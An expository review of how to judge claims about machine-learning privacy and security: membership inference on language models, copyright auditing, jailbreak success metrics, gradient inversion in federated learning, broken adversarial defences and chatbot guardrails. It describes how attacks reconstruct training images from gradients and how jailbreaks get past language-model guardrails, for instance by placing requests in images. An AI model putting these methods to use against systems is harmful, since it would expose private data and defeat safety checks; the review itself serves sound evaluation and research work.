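*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced the attack for classification models, and one of its datasets consisted of hospital discharge records. A researcher who trains such a model can split one pool of records at random into members and non-members. A researcher studying a large language model usually didn't train it and can't inspect the training text. Researchers therefore collect the non-members afterwards, and these may differ from the members in ways unrelated to the model.

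WikiMIA, a popular test set, took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events from 2023 onwards. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to tell the two groups apart without using any model. At a 5% false-positive rate, looking for dates identified 52.3% of members, and a simple classifier based on which words occurred identified 94.7%. The best published attack, which did use the model, had identified 43.2%.

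Their blind tests beat the published attacks on all eight test sets they examined. Some margins were small, such as 2.7% against 2.5% on scientific papers from adjacent months, but a blind test should do no better than chance. We therefore can't tell from the success of these attacks whether the models leak.

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a cleaner comparison. Some open models come with copies saved during training and a record of the order of their training data. Because the developers shuffled the data beforehand, text used just before a copy was saved should resemble text used just after. Blind tests on this split had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51, as expected. Wang and colleagues then tried six published attacks on five Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The attacks' AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly above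 chance. The margin of error is about 0.025 either way, so a very small leak could have gone undetected.

Wang and colleagues explain how a sensible precaution, deleting non-members that resemble the training data, can spoil a test set. If the developers have already removed duplicates within the training set, a rare text that occurred twice there remains only once, while one that occurs twice among the non-members remains twice. On some splits cleaned in this way, a classifier using only words reached an AUC of 0.86. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) also filters the non-members but then matches the two groups on three characteristics. It includes a deliberately mismatched version so that researchers can see how much an attack relies on the difference.

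Stronger attacks do find a leak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 language models of up to a billion parameters to compare how models behave when trained with and without a given text. When the target model had trained on its data once, as is common in large training runs, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on the model's size. For one model trained on the data ten times, it reached 0.797.

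The attack was right about 713 of the 1,000 texts it most confidently called members, but half the pool consisted of members. If members made up only 1% of the pool, about one in forty positive verdicts at the same threshold would be correct. Verdicts on individual texts could also change when Hayes and colleagues retrained the model with its data in a different order. They could not get the model to reproduce any of the 713 and estimated that even the easiest would take more than 230,000 attempts, so a membership result does not support a headline about extracting training data.

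Together, the two papers show that language models can leak membership, at least on this scale, and that the low-compute attacks most people can run mostly fail to detect it. A group that tries only low-compute attacks can report that they failed, but it has no grounds for calling the model private.

### Membership inference as evidence of data use

Authors and publishers want to use membership inference attacks to prove that a vendor trained a model on their work. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is statistically unsound. A court would need to know how often the test gives a positive result when the vendor did not use the work. Measuring that would require retraining the vendor's model without the work, which no outsider can do. Running the test on other documents is not an adequate substitute,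 because the model may respond unusually to the disputed document for reasons other than having been trained on it.

An author could instead compare the probabilities a model assigns to the published text and to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues counter with a hypothetical case in which J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list. A model that was never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the other names on the list, because it would have been trained on reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan pages about him.

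A defendant in a lawsuit could raise further objections. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a real member, so a defendant could undermine the accusation by producing a few such examples. A vendor could also paraphrase texts before training on them. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, found that this sharply weakened the membership signals, though some leakage remained. They conclude that membership inference is insufficient evidence on its own. They also point out that the court in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) relied on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

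Other researchers think better statistics can solve the problem. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that provably limits the rate of false identifications among the texts it selects. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even an incomplete list of documents with strong membership evidence can support a copyright claim and give investigators leads. In the cases it examines, the evidence is stronger for data used after the main training phase, possibly because models see that data repeatedly.

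Both methods need a set of known non-members that otherwise resemble the disputed texts, and Zhang and colleagues say an outsider can't reliably get one. Nobody disputes the mathematics, only the assumption that such a set is available. A vendor that had set aside a random sample of its data could supply one, but it could also just disclose what it trained on. Without the vendor's help, the sceptics have the better case when the disputed texts are already in circulation.

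Authors who prepare before publication are in a stronger position. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a random string in each text. If the string is drawn from 1,000 equally likely ones, a model that was not trained on the text has at most a 10 in 1,000 chance of ranking it among the ten most probable. They also accept statistical watermarks as evidence, and the extraction of long passages that a model would be very unlikely to produce by accident.

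*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that its watermark was detectable in 73.4% of cases at a 1% false positive rate, for a model with 7 billion parameters and an injection rate of 10%. The paper correctly calls the resulting likelihood ratio of 73.4 strong evidence by forensic standards, but the base rate also matters in court. A judge who had thought there was a 1% chance that the vendor used the text should raise that estimate to about 43% after a positive detection.

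### Counting successful attacks on chatbots

Papers on chatbot safeguards usually report an attack success rate, the share of forbidden requests for which the attack worked. It is easy to check whether an image classifier has mistaken a stop sign for something else, but deciding whether a chatbot has given harmful help takes judgement, and researchers usually leave that decision to an automatic scorer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that many scorers count any response that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless.

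Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested how the scoring method affects the measured success rate. They ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 forbidden requests and scored the responses in several ways. The average success rate was 68.3% when the scorer only looked for the wording of a refusal, and 26.8% when a language model also judged how specific and convincing the answer was. For one family of attacks, the rate fell from 96.0% to 2.7%, which moved it from first place among the eight to last. The team read 50 of that family's responses from one model and found that 31 merely restated the request.

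Their second scorer can't be treated as ground truth either, because nobody had checked that version of it against human judgements. Scorers also differ in more than strictness. A third one, a trained classifier, gave one family of attacks a success rate of 0%, while the language model gave it 37.3%.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared scorers with human judges. Of 330 responses in which GPT-4o mini had not refused, the judges found only 73 real successes, or 22%. Counting every non-refusal as a success would therefore have overstated successes more than fourfold. The share will differ for other attacks and models.

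Mu's results also show why a scorer's own accuracy can mislead. One widely used scorer agreed with the human judges 85.5% of the time, but a scorer that marked every attack as failed would have agreed 78% of the time. The widely used scorer's precision was 64.7%. It counted about 85 successes (calculated from Mu's figures), of which 30 were false, and missed 18 real ones. These errors partly cancel, so the total is only slightly too high, but they may not cancel for a different attack. The best of the six scorers had a false-positive rate of 3.9% on the same responses.

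The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, there is a 60% chance that at least one of 90 succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 responses from one model to each of the 50 requests in its original wording, with no attack. The refusal-wording scorer reported success on 100% of the requests and the language-model scorer on 50%. An exact abstract therefore gives the success rate, the number of attempts and the definition of success. If the scorer only looked for refusals, the authors can claim that the chatbot failed to refuse, but they need to check the content of its answers before claiming that it gave harmful help.

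## A worked case: gradient inversion in federated learning

Hospitals can use federated learning to train a joint model for reading X-rays without the X-rays ever leaving the hospital. In each round, a server averages the hospitals' updates and sends each hospital the new model.

Gradient inversion is an attack that reconstructs training data, such as X-rays, from the model updates shared in federated learning. Since 2019, researchers have published claims about it that range from near-total exposure to very little risk. The results differ mostly because later studies changed the batch size, the model or what the attacker knew, not because they found mistakes in the earlier experiments.

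### Why an update can reveal its input

In the simplest form of federated learning, the update is a gradient, a list with one number for each parameter that shows how fast the model's error changes as that parameter changes. Suppose that the model begins with a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every pixel:

y_i = W_i · x + b_i

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, W_i is the list of weights for output y_i, and b_i is the bias, a single number. Let c_i be the rate at which the model's error changes with y_i. By the chain rule, the weight gradient is c_i times x, and the bias gradient is c_i. As Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robbing the Fed*, the server can recover x exactly by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient for any output where c_i is not zero.

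If an image has three pixels, (0.2, 0.9, 0.5), and c_i is 4, the hospital sends a weight gradient of (0.8, 3.6, 2.0) and a bias gradient of 4. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient recovers the image.

Now suppose the hospital adds the gradients of two images before sending them. The second image is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), and its c_i is 1. The totals are (1.4, 3.7, 2.3) and 5, and division gives (0.28, 0.74, 0.46), a blend of four parts the first image and one part the second. A blend of 64 images usually resembles none of them, but it still carries some information. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses the fact that the shares in a correctly scaled blend add up to one as an extra clue for the attacker.

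Hospitals often take several training steps and send only the total change. Repeating the step on one image does not hide it in this layer, because the total change in the weights is still a multiple of that image. If each step uses different images, the total change blends them all, in proportions that depend on intermediate versions of the model that the server never receives.

Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, where simple division does not work. The attacker can instead start with random noise x′ and a guessed label y′, compute the gradient they would produce, and keep adjusting them to minimise

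‖∇L(x′, y′) − g‖²,

where L is the model's error and g is the gradient the hospital sent. If only one image could have produced g, the noise should gradually turn into that image.

### From small pictures to photographs

Zhu, Liu and Han (*Deep Leakage from Gradients*, 2019) used this matching method to recover handwritten digits, house numbers, faces and small photographs of objects, almost pixel for pixel. They also recovered most of the wording of three sentences from a conference website. Their attacker was a server or fellow participant who knew the model and saw another participant's gradient. The attack worked on batches of up to eight images and on images of up to 64 × 64 pixels. The image model had random weights, and they had altered its design to make the mathematics work.

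The abstract claims little more than that sharing gradients is not always safe, but it omits the limits on batch size and resolution, which appear near the end of the paper.

Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, objected that earlier attacks had succeeded only in "contrived settings". Their attack compares only the directions of the two gradients and penalises speckled images. They scored the results by peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better. On a trained network of a standard type, their attack scored 14.0 and the older method 6.9. But on the small untrained network that Zhu and colleagues had used, the older method scored 46.3 and theirs 18.0.

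They also recovered recognisable photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, one at a time from a trained classifier. The leakage varied widely between images. They recovered two pictures of fish clearly, but almost nothing usable of a black swan.

The attacker in these experiments ran an honest but curious server, which means they followed the agreed procedure and sent out the genuine model, but kept each participant's updates and tried to extract data from them. An attacker running a malicious server also alters the model so that the updates leak more.

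Geiping and colleagues then tested whether averaging protects users' privacy. With one image and an untrained network, 100 local steps did not reduce the quality of the reconstruction. With a batch of 100 small images, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, and the paper displays the five best. They wrote in the abstract that averaging over several images "does not protect the user's privacy", but in the introduction they wrote, more precisely, that it does not guarantee the privacy of all user data. A hospital manager who read only the abstract could easily think that a typical X-ray in a batch of 100 was recoverable.

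### Two assumptions about what the attacker knows

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that this attack depended on the attacker knowing the batch statistics and the label of each image, neither of which participants need to share. Many image models use batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network by the mean and variance of the current batch, and the published attack code gave those values to the attacker. Huang and colleagues call both assumptions implicit, although Geiping and colleagues had stated the one about labels openly.

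An attacker can often work out the labels from the gradient if no two images in the batch share a label. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so any batch of more than ten images must contain repeated labels.

Huang and colleagues used LPIPS, a score for how different two images look, to measure the effect of withholding the batch statistics. Lower scores mean more leakage. For batches of 32 small images with known labels, withholding the statistics raised the average score only from 0.45 to 0.48, but raised the score of the best reconstruction from 0.18 to 0.29. The effect was much larger on ImageNet photographs, where even the best reconstruction of a single photograph was unrecognisable. For small images, batch size mattered more than the statistics. When the attacker had both the statistics and the labels, increasing the batch from one image to 16 raised the average score from 0.19 to 0.45.

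The conclusion that relaxing the assumptions can "significantly weaken" the attack is well supported for photographs. For small images, most of the average protection came from the batch. The same experiments showed that one proposed defence, setting some of the gradient's entries to zero, was too weak. Zhu and colleagues had reported that zeroing more than about 20% of the entries stopped their attack. Against the newer attack, images were still recognisable with 90% of the entries zeroed. Stopping it required zeroing 99.9%, which cut the model's accuracy from 93.4% to 83.6%.

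Whether an attacker has the batch statistics depends on how the system is set up. Participants often share a running average of them, and after one training step with the usual settings,

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × batch mean.

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) point out in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* that the server can compute the batch mean as 10 × new − 9 × old, because it sent out the old average. The assumption that Huang and colleagues called strong therefore holds exactly in a system that shares running averages after every step, but fails in one that keeps them private.

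In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) simulated nine participants training a classifier on chest X-rays, then repeated the experiment with photographs of the retina. They worked at NVIDIA, which makes software for federated learning. Eight participants had between 8 and 512 images and used batches of four or eight, while the ninth had a single image. The attacker was an honest but curious server that saw the batch statistics and started its reconstructions from an average chest X-ray.

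Geiping and colleagues' attack failed even against the ninth participant because it did not account for batch statistics that change during training. Hatamizadeh and colleagues called such attacks impractical when these statistics change, and built one that tracks the changes. They used it to recover the ninth participant's X-ray but found no measurable leak from the other eight.

Their choice of baseline matters here. All chest X-rays look alike, and the average image that the attacker started from already had a similarity of 0.37 to the ninth participant's X-ray, on a scale where 1 means identical. They therefore counted as leakage only the improvement over the starting image:

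(similarity of reconstruction − similarity of starting image) / similarity of starting image.

Late in training, the attack on the larger participants produced convincing X-rays that matched nobody in the data. Without the baseline, a reader could have mistaken them for evidence of a serious breach.

This study tested one attack on a few simulated participants, so it did not show that training on two images is enough for safety. A hospital would rarely train on a single image, but federated learning also runs on phones, and a phone may well have only one new picture.

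### Servers that alter the model

All the findings that narrowed the threat depend on the assumption that the server sends out the genuine model. Fowl and colleagues found this assumption odd, because somebody who runs the server and wants the data can change the model. Their malicious server adds a small layer at the front. Each of the layer's outputs is the same property of the image, such as its average brightness, minus a different threshold. The layer then replaces negative outputs with zero, as many networks do, and an image whose output is zero contributes nothing to that output's gradient.

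The gradient for a threshold of 0.50 therefore blends all images brighter than 0.50, and the gradient for 0.51 blends all those brighter than 0.51. When the server subtracts one gradient from the other, only images with a brightness between 0.50 and 0.51 remain. If only one image remains, division recovers it exactly. Fowl and colleagues calculate that a server with 156 brightness bands can expect to recover more than half of a batch of 64 images perfectly. The server needs only a rough idea of how bright the participants' images are.

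Boenisch and colleagues' attack uses altered weights instead of brightness bands, so that each first-layer output responds to few images. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) reports that the attack recovers about half of a batch of 100 images with 1,000 outputs, and a smaller share of larger batches.

Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recover more images by working in rounds. They first recover every image that is the only one contributing to some output's gradient. They then compute what those images contributed to the other outputs and subtract it, which leaves some outputs with only one unknown image. They recover those images and repeat the process. A malicious server that also adjusted the biases recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred images on many of their datasets.

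In their most surprising result, an honest but curious server recovered 99.7% of batches of 64 ImageNet photographs and 94.7% of batches of 128. But the network had just two layers, both fully connected, and the participants took only one training step. In the abstract, the pair describe the server as observing "an honestly trained network", but the networks in these tests were untrained, with random weights. The attack was also much weaker on other data, recovering 67% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 at a batch size of 128, and under 2% of handwritten digits.

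Researchers disagree about how likely a malicious server is to escape detection. Valadi and colleagues set such attacks aside, partly because other work has shown that participants can detect the changes. Fowl and colleagues think that even a person inspecting the parameters would struggle to spot their layer, because the server can shuffle the thresholds and add decoys. Even if the changes are detectable, a hospital is protected only if it checks the models it receives before running them.

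### Secure aggregation and differential privacy

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of many participants' updates. Huang and colleagues point out that an honest but curious server can still attack the sum. If 50 hospitals each contribute the gradient of eight images, the sum is effectively the gradient of one batch of 400, and the server cannot tell which hospital a recovered image came from.

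How much secure aggregation helps depends on the server. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's tests on ImageNet, an honest but curious server recovered 6.8% of a batch of 400, or about 27 images, while a malicious server with no sample data recovered 82%. Both figures come from the two-layer network, which suits the attack, but the gap between them shows why researchers have to specify the kind of server when they make claims about secure aggregation.

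Fowl and colleagues also describe a variant that targets a single image in a batch of 4,096. If the server sets a brightness band that catches one image per batch on average, it will catch exactly one about 37% of the time, and it can try again in the next round.

Differential privacy protects against both kinds of server if each hospital limits every record's influence and adds noise before sending its update. The guarantee holds whatever the server does with the update, although the privacy loss adds up over the rounds. If the server adds the noise instead, the finished model may be safer to publish, but the server has already seen the raw updates.

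Adding noise makes the model less accurate. Zhu and colleagues tried four levels of noise, and the lowest that stopped their attack cut a model's accuracy from 76.3% to about 45%. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also used noise to stop the leak from the ninth participant, and again lost some accuracy. They describe one of their schemes as differential privacy, but it scales the noise to the update and doesn't limit any record's contribution, so it provides no value of ε and shows only how much noise stops one particular attack.

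*Fractional-Order Federated Learning* (2026) handles this distinction well. It proposes a training method that rescales updates, which might disrupt a simple attack, but it disclaims any formal privacy guarantee because an attacker who knew the algorithm and its settings could in principle undo the rescaling.

### The evidence since 2025

Valadi and colleagues, several of whom work at Scaleout Systems, which develops federated-learning software, ran the most detailed recent test of an honest but curious server. They gave the attacker nearly every advantage: one image per batch, one training step, known labels and a target chosen for being vulnerable. Only one of five modern classifiers, Swin-T, leaked a partly recognisable picture when tested on ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. Adding a second image to the batch reduced that reconstruction almost entirely to noise. Three object detectors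 leaked nothing recognisable in their normal training mode.

Small design details decided some of the outcomes. Two versions of the classifier ResNet-18 differ only in whether normalisation comes before or after each convolution. The attack worked on the version that normalises before and failed on the one that normalises after, so "ResNet-18" alone is not a sufficient description of the target.

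An attack may fail because it is poorly designed, not because the model is resistant. To check for this, Valadi and colleagues moved in small steps from random noise to the true image and compared each step with ten random steps of the same length. For the detectors in training mode, at least one random step improved the match with the gradient more than the step towards the true image in 88% to 97% of comparisons. The gradient match would therefore have given an attacker starting from noise almost no guidance towards the image. However, the check could not separate vulnerable from resistant models at ImageNet size, so the finding about modern classifiers rests on failed attacks against one photograph, judged partly by eye.

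Valadi and colleagues also limit their conclusion to attackers who have no model of what the images should look like. They cite an attack that used such a model to reconstruct 224 × 224 images. They warn that common medical set-ups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

They report that three 2025 reviews, led by Du, Carletti and Guo, share their central conclusion that realistic conditions limit the attack far more than early demonstrations implied. But work on stronger attacks has continued, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists extensions to large batches, text, and leakage that builds up over several rounds.

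These differences have affected at least one real project. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023, the Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the models they exchanged might contain sensitive information that another participant could extract by gradient inversion, though not easily. According to Valadi and colleagues, the providers therefore did not extend the project.

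It is hard to say whether the regulator was too cautious, because the project used tables of patient data and most of the evidence on both sides concerns images. Models for tables often begin with a fully connected layer, where exact recovery is possible. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's tests on a table of smartphone motion data, an honest but curious server recovered whole batches of 64, again from an untrained network.

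The table below sets sentences that the studies support beside broader ones that they do not.

| Evidence | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Gradients from small batches of small images can reveal the images. | Anyone who shares gradients reveals their data. |
| Geiping and colleagues | A few images in a batch of 100 were still recognisable. | Averaging over 100 images gives no protection. |
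| Huang and colleagues | Without the batch statistics, the attack failed on single ImageNet photographs. | The attack is harmless if participants keep their batch statistics private. |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Of nine simulated participants, only the one with a single image measurably leaked. | Hospitals with more than one image are safe. |
| Fowl and colleagues | A malicious server that adds a layer can expect to recover over half of a batch of 64. | Any server can read large batches. |
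| Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi | An honest but curious server can recover nearly all of 128 photographs from an untrained two-layer network. | Ordinary training of image classifiers exposes batches of 128. |
| Valadi and colleagues | Four of five modern classifiers resisted an honest but curious server that had no model of the images. | Modern classifiers are immune to gradient inversion. |

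## Showing that a defence fails

Secure aggregation's designers promise only that the server will see nothing except the sum of the updates, so the malicious server that recovered most of a batch of images did not break it. But a defence that was promised to prevent gradient inversion by zeroing a fifth of a gradient's entries would be broken, because a later attack succeeded even when far more entries were zeroed.

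A defence is broken if its designers' claim is false under the threat model they stated. Suppose they claimed protection against changes of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, and a researcher's attack succeeds with changes of 80. The researcher may well want to publish this limit, since real attackers don't have to respect the bound, but should say that the defence doesn't protect against larger changes, not that it is broken. If the designers never stated a threat model, the researcher has to explain which reading of their claim the attack tested.

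### Guarantees and measured rates

A single counterexample refutes a guarantee, which covers every case that meets its conditions, but not a measured success rate, which already allows for failures. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, draw this distinction for image classifiers. A certificate guarantees that no permitted change to a particular image will alter the model's answer, so one permitted change that does alter it proves the certificate false. But if a defence has a robust accuracy of 48% (the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack), the model already fails on 52% of them, and one more failure does not refute that figure. To refute it, an attacker must push the rate well below 48% on a fair sample, using changes of the permitted size.

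Hand-picked cases cannot refute a claim about a defence's average robustness. Jung and Szyller planted mislabelled canaries in the training data, much as Aerni and colleagues did for privacy. In one model trained to resist attacks, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.8% of images, while 91.1% of the canaries the model had learned could be pushed back to their true labels. But the canaries were chosen to be weak spots, so their higher rate does not show that the average is wrong.

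Many certificates rely on a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how fast the gap between the model's top score and any other score can change as the image changes. If the gap is m, no change of size ε or less can alter the answer as long as

m > L × ε.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that an earlier program for issuing certificates could compute an L that was far too small. They took an unprotected digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. These changes cancel out, but they led the program to certify nearly all of the 10,000 test images. Tobler and colleagues found counterexamples for 8,682 of them. A single counterexample would have refuted the guarantee, but finding so many shows how badly somebody who published such a model could mislead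 its users.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier and proved its code correct, on the stated assumption that the model calculates with exact numbers, whereas real computers round them. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for certificates that fail because of rounding. On three ordinarily trained models, a search of the certified test images found no failures at the usual bounds, and the only failures involved changes of about two millionths or less. Murray then added huge offsets inside the digit model that should cancel out but magnify the rounding errors. After this change, 24 of 9,549 certified images had a counterexample within the usual bound. The original guarantee still holds under its stated assumption, but it doesn't cover models run on ordinary hardware. Murray's account states its scope exactly because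 it separates the results for ordinary models from those for the sabotaged one.

A counterexample to a claim of differential privacy is a pair of datasets, and showing that the claim fails on them takes statistics. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested a training method with a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on a set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image. Their test for the extra image flagged 4,922 of the models trained on it and 174 of the others, a ratio of 28. An ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of at most about 1.2. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε had to be above 2.79. They calculated that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

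### Faults in the idea, the code and the test

That failure came from a coding error. The designers had wrongly divided by the batch size, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. They acknowledged the error and set about adding more noise. The corrected noise makes the model much less accurate, so the reported results no longer hold, although the mathematical idea does. Tramèr and colleagues therefore wrote that the *implementation* does not satisfy the claimed guarantee.

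Such bugs are common. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source differential-privacy libraries and found 13 violations. They ran each algorithm with the same random numbers on two datasets that differed in one person's record, and compared the values inside the program. This method locates the fault, which an attack on the finished output cannot do.

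To show that the idea behind a defence is broken, an attacker needs an argument that covers every correct implementation. Tobler and colleagues made a small argument of this kind against the same certification method. The method estimated L with a procedure that can approach the true value from below, but a certificate needs an upper limit, so even flawless code could issue false certificates. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, used theory and experiments to make a much broader case against defences that randomly transform an image before passing it to the model. Concluding that randomness cannot protect classifiers would still go too far, because randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an image, comes with a probabilistic guarantee.

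An evaluation is faulty when it could not have detected the failure it was meant to detect. The defence may never have worked, even if its code has no errors.

| Fault | Evidence needed | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | An argument that applies to every correct implementation | "No version of this method can guarantee the stated bound." |
| Implementation | A failure in the released code, traced to a departure from the published algorithm | "The released code does not satisfy the claimed ε of 0.21." |
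| Evaluation | A sound test with a different result, or a reported figure that is impossible | "Robust accuracy is 11%, not the 62% that the original test gave." |

### Adaptive attacks

Most faulty evaluations rely on attacks that were not adapted to the defence. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Non-adaptive attacks usually follow the model's gradient towards a wrong answer. If a defence adds randomness or a calculation that is hard to differentiate, the gradient may no longer lead there, and the attack fails even though small changes to the image would still fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking.

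*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how much difference adaptation can make. The defence gives the model noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of the model's layers. Its designers had tested it with AutoAttack, a standard package of attacks. Zhang and colleagues reran that test on CIFAR-10, allowing each colour value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255, and got a robust accuracy of 61.8%.

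A basic gradient attack with 500 steps lowered accuracy to 54.0%. The team then designed the hostile images on a copy of the model that simply averaged the layers' predictions, and tried them on the real model, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over many random runs lowered it to 27.5%, and using more steps and a different measure of error lowered it to 11.3%. None of these techniques was new. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best combination of attacks cut robust accuracy from 47.9% to 13.6%. Each figure is approximate because it comes from 100 test images, but sampling error cannot explain drops this large.

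A simple check would have revealed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues retrained the model's last layer so that every test image was certain to have a nearby adversarial example, then ran the original evaluation on the retrained model. A sound attack should have found an adversarial example for every image, but the evaluation's attack succeeded only 60% of the time.

Defences for language models have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 recent defences, most of them with an attack success rate above 90%. The original evaluations of most of the 12 had reported rates near zero.

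### The Sabre dispute

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer-security conference, accepted a paper on Sabre, a defence for image classifiers, for its 2024 meeting. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) argued that the reviewers could have seen from the figures in the Sabre paper that its evaluation was wrong.

One figure showed accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, when an attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.5. Pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). For any pixel value x_i,

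|x_i − 0.5| ≤ 0.5,

so the attacker can turn every image in the collection into the same plain grey square. The model then receives the same input each time and cannot know which digit it used to be. If it always answers "7", it is right about the sevens and wrong about everything else. With ten classes of equal size, no model can score above 10%, however its designers built or trained it. (MNIST's classes are slightly unequal, which raises the ceiling by about one percentage point.) Carlini's post gives Sabre's reported accuracy at this point as over 60%.

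The Sabre paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% under attack. The authors explained that their defence removes noise from the image, which improves accuracy. Carlini replied that in that case an attacker who left the image unchanged would do more damage than the attacks in the paper. An attacker is always allowed to leave the image unchanged, so a competent attack can never raise accuracy.

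Attackers can use similar checks on their own work. If an attack may set every pixel to any value, it can turn any image into any other, and accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports an attack that left a model 16% accurate under these conditions. The paper attributes the remaining accuracy to gradient masking rather than to an unusually strong model, and uses a refined version of a different attack for its main analysis.

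An impossible figure shows that an evaluation is wrong, but not that the defence fails against smaller changes, such as the 0.3 customary for MNIST. Carlini therefore needed a working attack. When part of a defence has no usable gradient, attackers often run the real calculation forwards and use a simpler one to compute the gradient. Sabre's test code did this where it should not have. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), Carlini reports that he removed the substitution by changing one line, and that robust accuracy fell to 0%.

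According to Carlini, the authors answered that their first code release had been incomplete. They sent a new version that added a rounding step, which they said they had left out of the paper for lack of space and because it was not fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that if the defence fails without the step, the paper should have described it. He then defeated the new version by again changing one line, this time to add a substitution that the test code lacked.

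The authors replied that this fix was also incomplete and needed an adjustment for CIFAR-10. Over the next six weeks, Carlini emailed them six times for the code or a description of the adjustment. He received neither, and an appeal to the conference's programme chairs did not help. He published on 6 May 2024, about two weeks before the conference. Later that month, the authors sent code with extensive changes, and he defeated the defence by disabling one line.

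No later code release could make the published figures correct, because the 10% ceiling applies to every possible model. The public release could plausibly have been incomplete, though, and Carlini accepted that code can have bugs. The attacks justify calling each tested version broken, but they don't prove that nobody could build a working defence from Sabre's idea. After two failed repairs, the burden of proof is on its designers.

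### How much protection a guardrail adds

Chatbot developers often add a guardrail, a separate program that reads each request and blocks dangerous ones before they reach the model. The model can also refuse, and published safety figures usually combine both kinds of refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated them in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. The guardrail returns a fixed message when it blocks a request, so the team could count exact copies of that message and use a language model to identify the other refusals.

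The testers tried one text-reading guardrail on two open models, with 100 harmful requests per test. When the attacker encoded the requests as text, the guardrail blocked 28 to 30 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail accounted for 41% to 45% of the requests stopped. Its share was 0% when the attacker put the requests in pictures, which it could not read, and 99% when the testers showed it the plain request behind each encoded attack. No real guardrail would have the plain request, but the released code of one defence makes this mistake easy because it has only one field for both the plain request and the encoded attack.

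These shares show which part of the system refused, not how much harm the guardrail prevented, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway. To measure the guardrail's effect, the team compared each system with the same model without a guardrail. In the realistic text setting, the guardrail reduced the attack success rate by 9 to 20 percentage points, though one of the four reductions was not statistically significant. When the plain request was visible, the guardrail appeared to reduce the rate by 38 to 59 points. Zhang and colleagues caution that these figures will differ for other models and defences.

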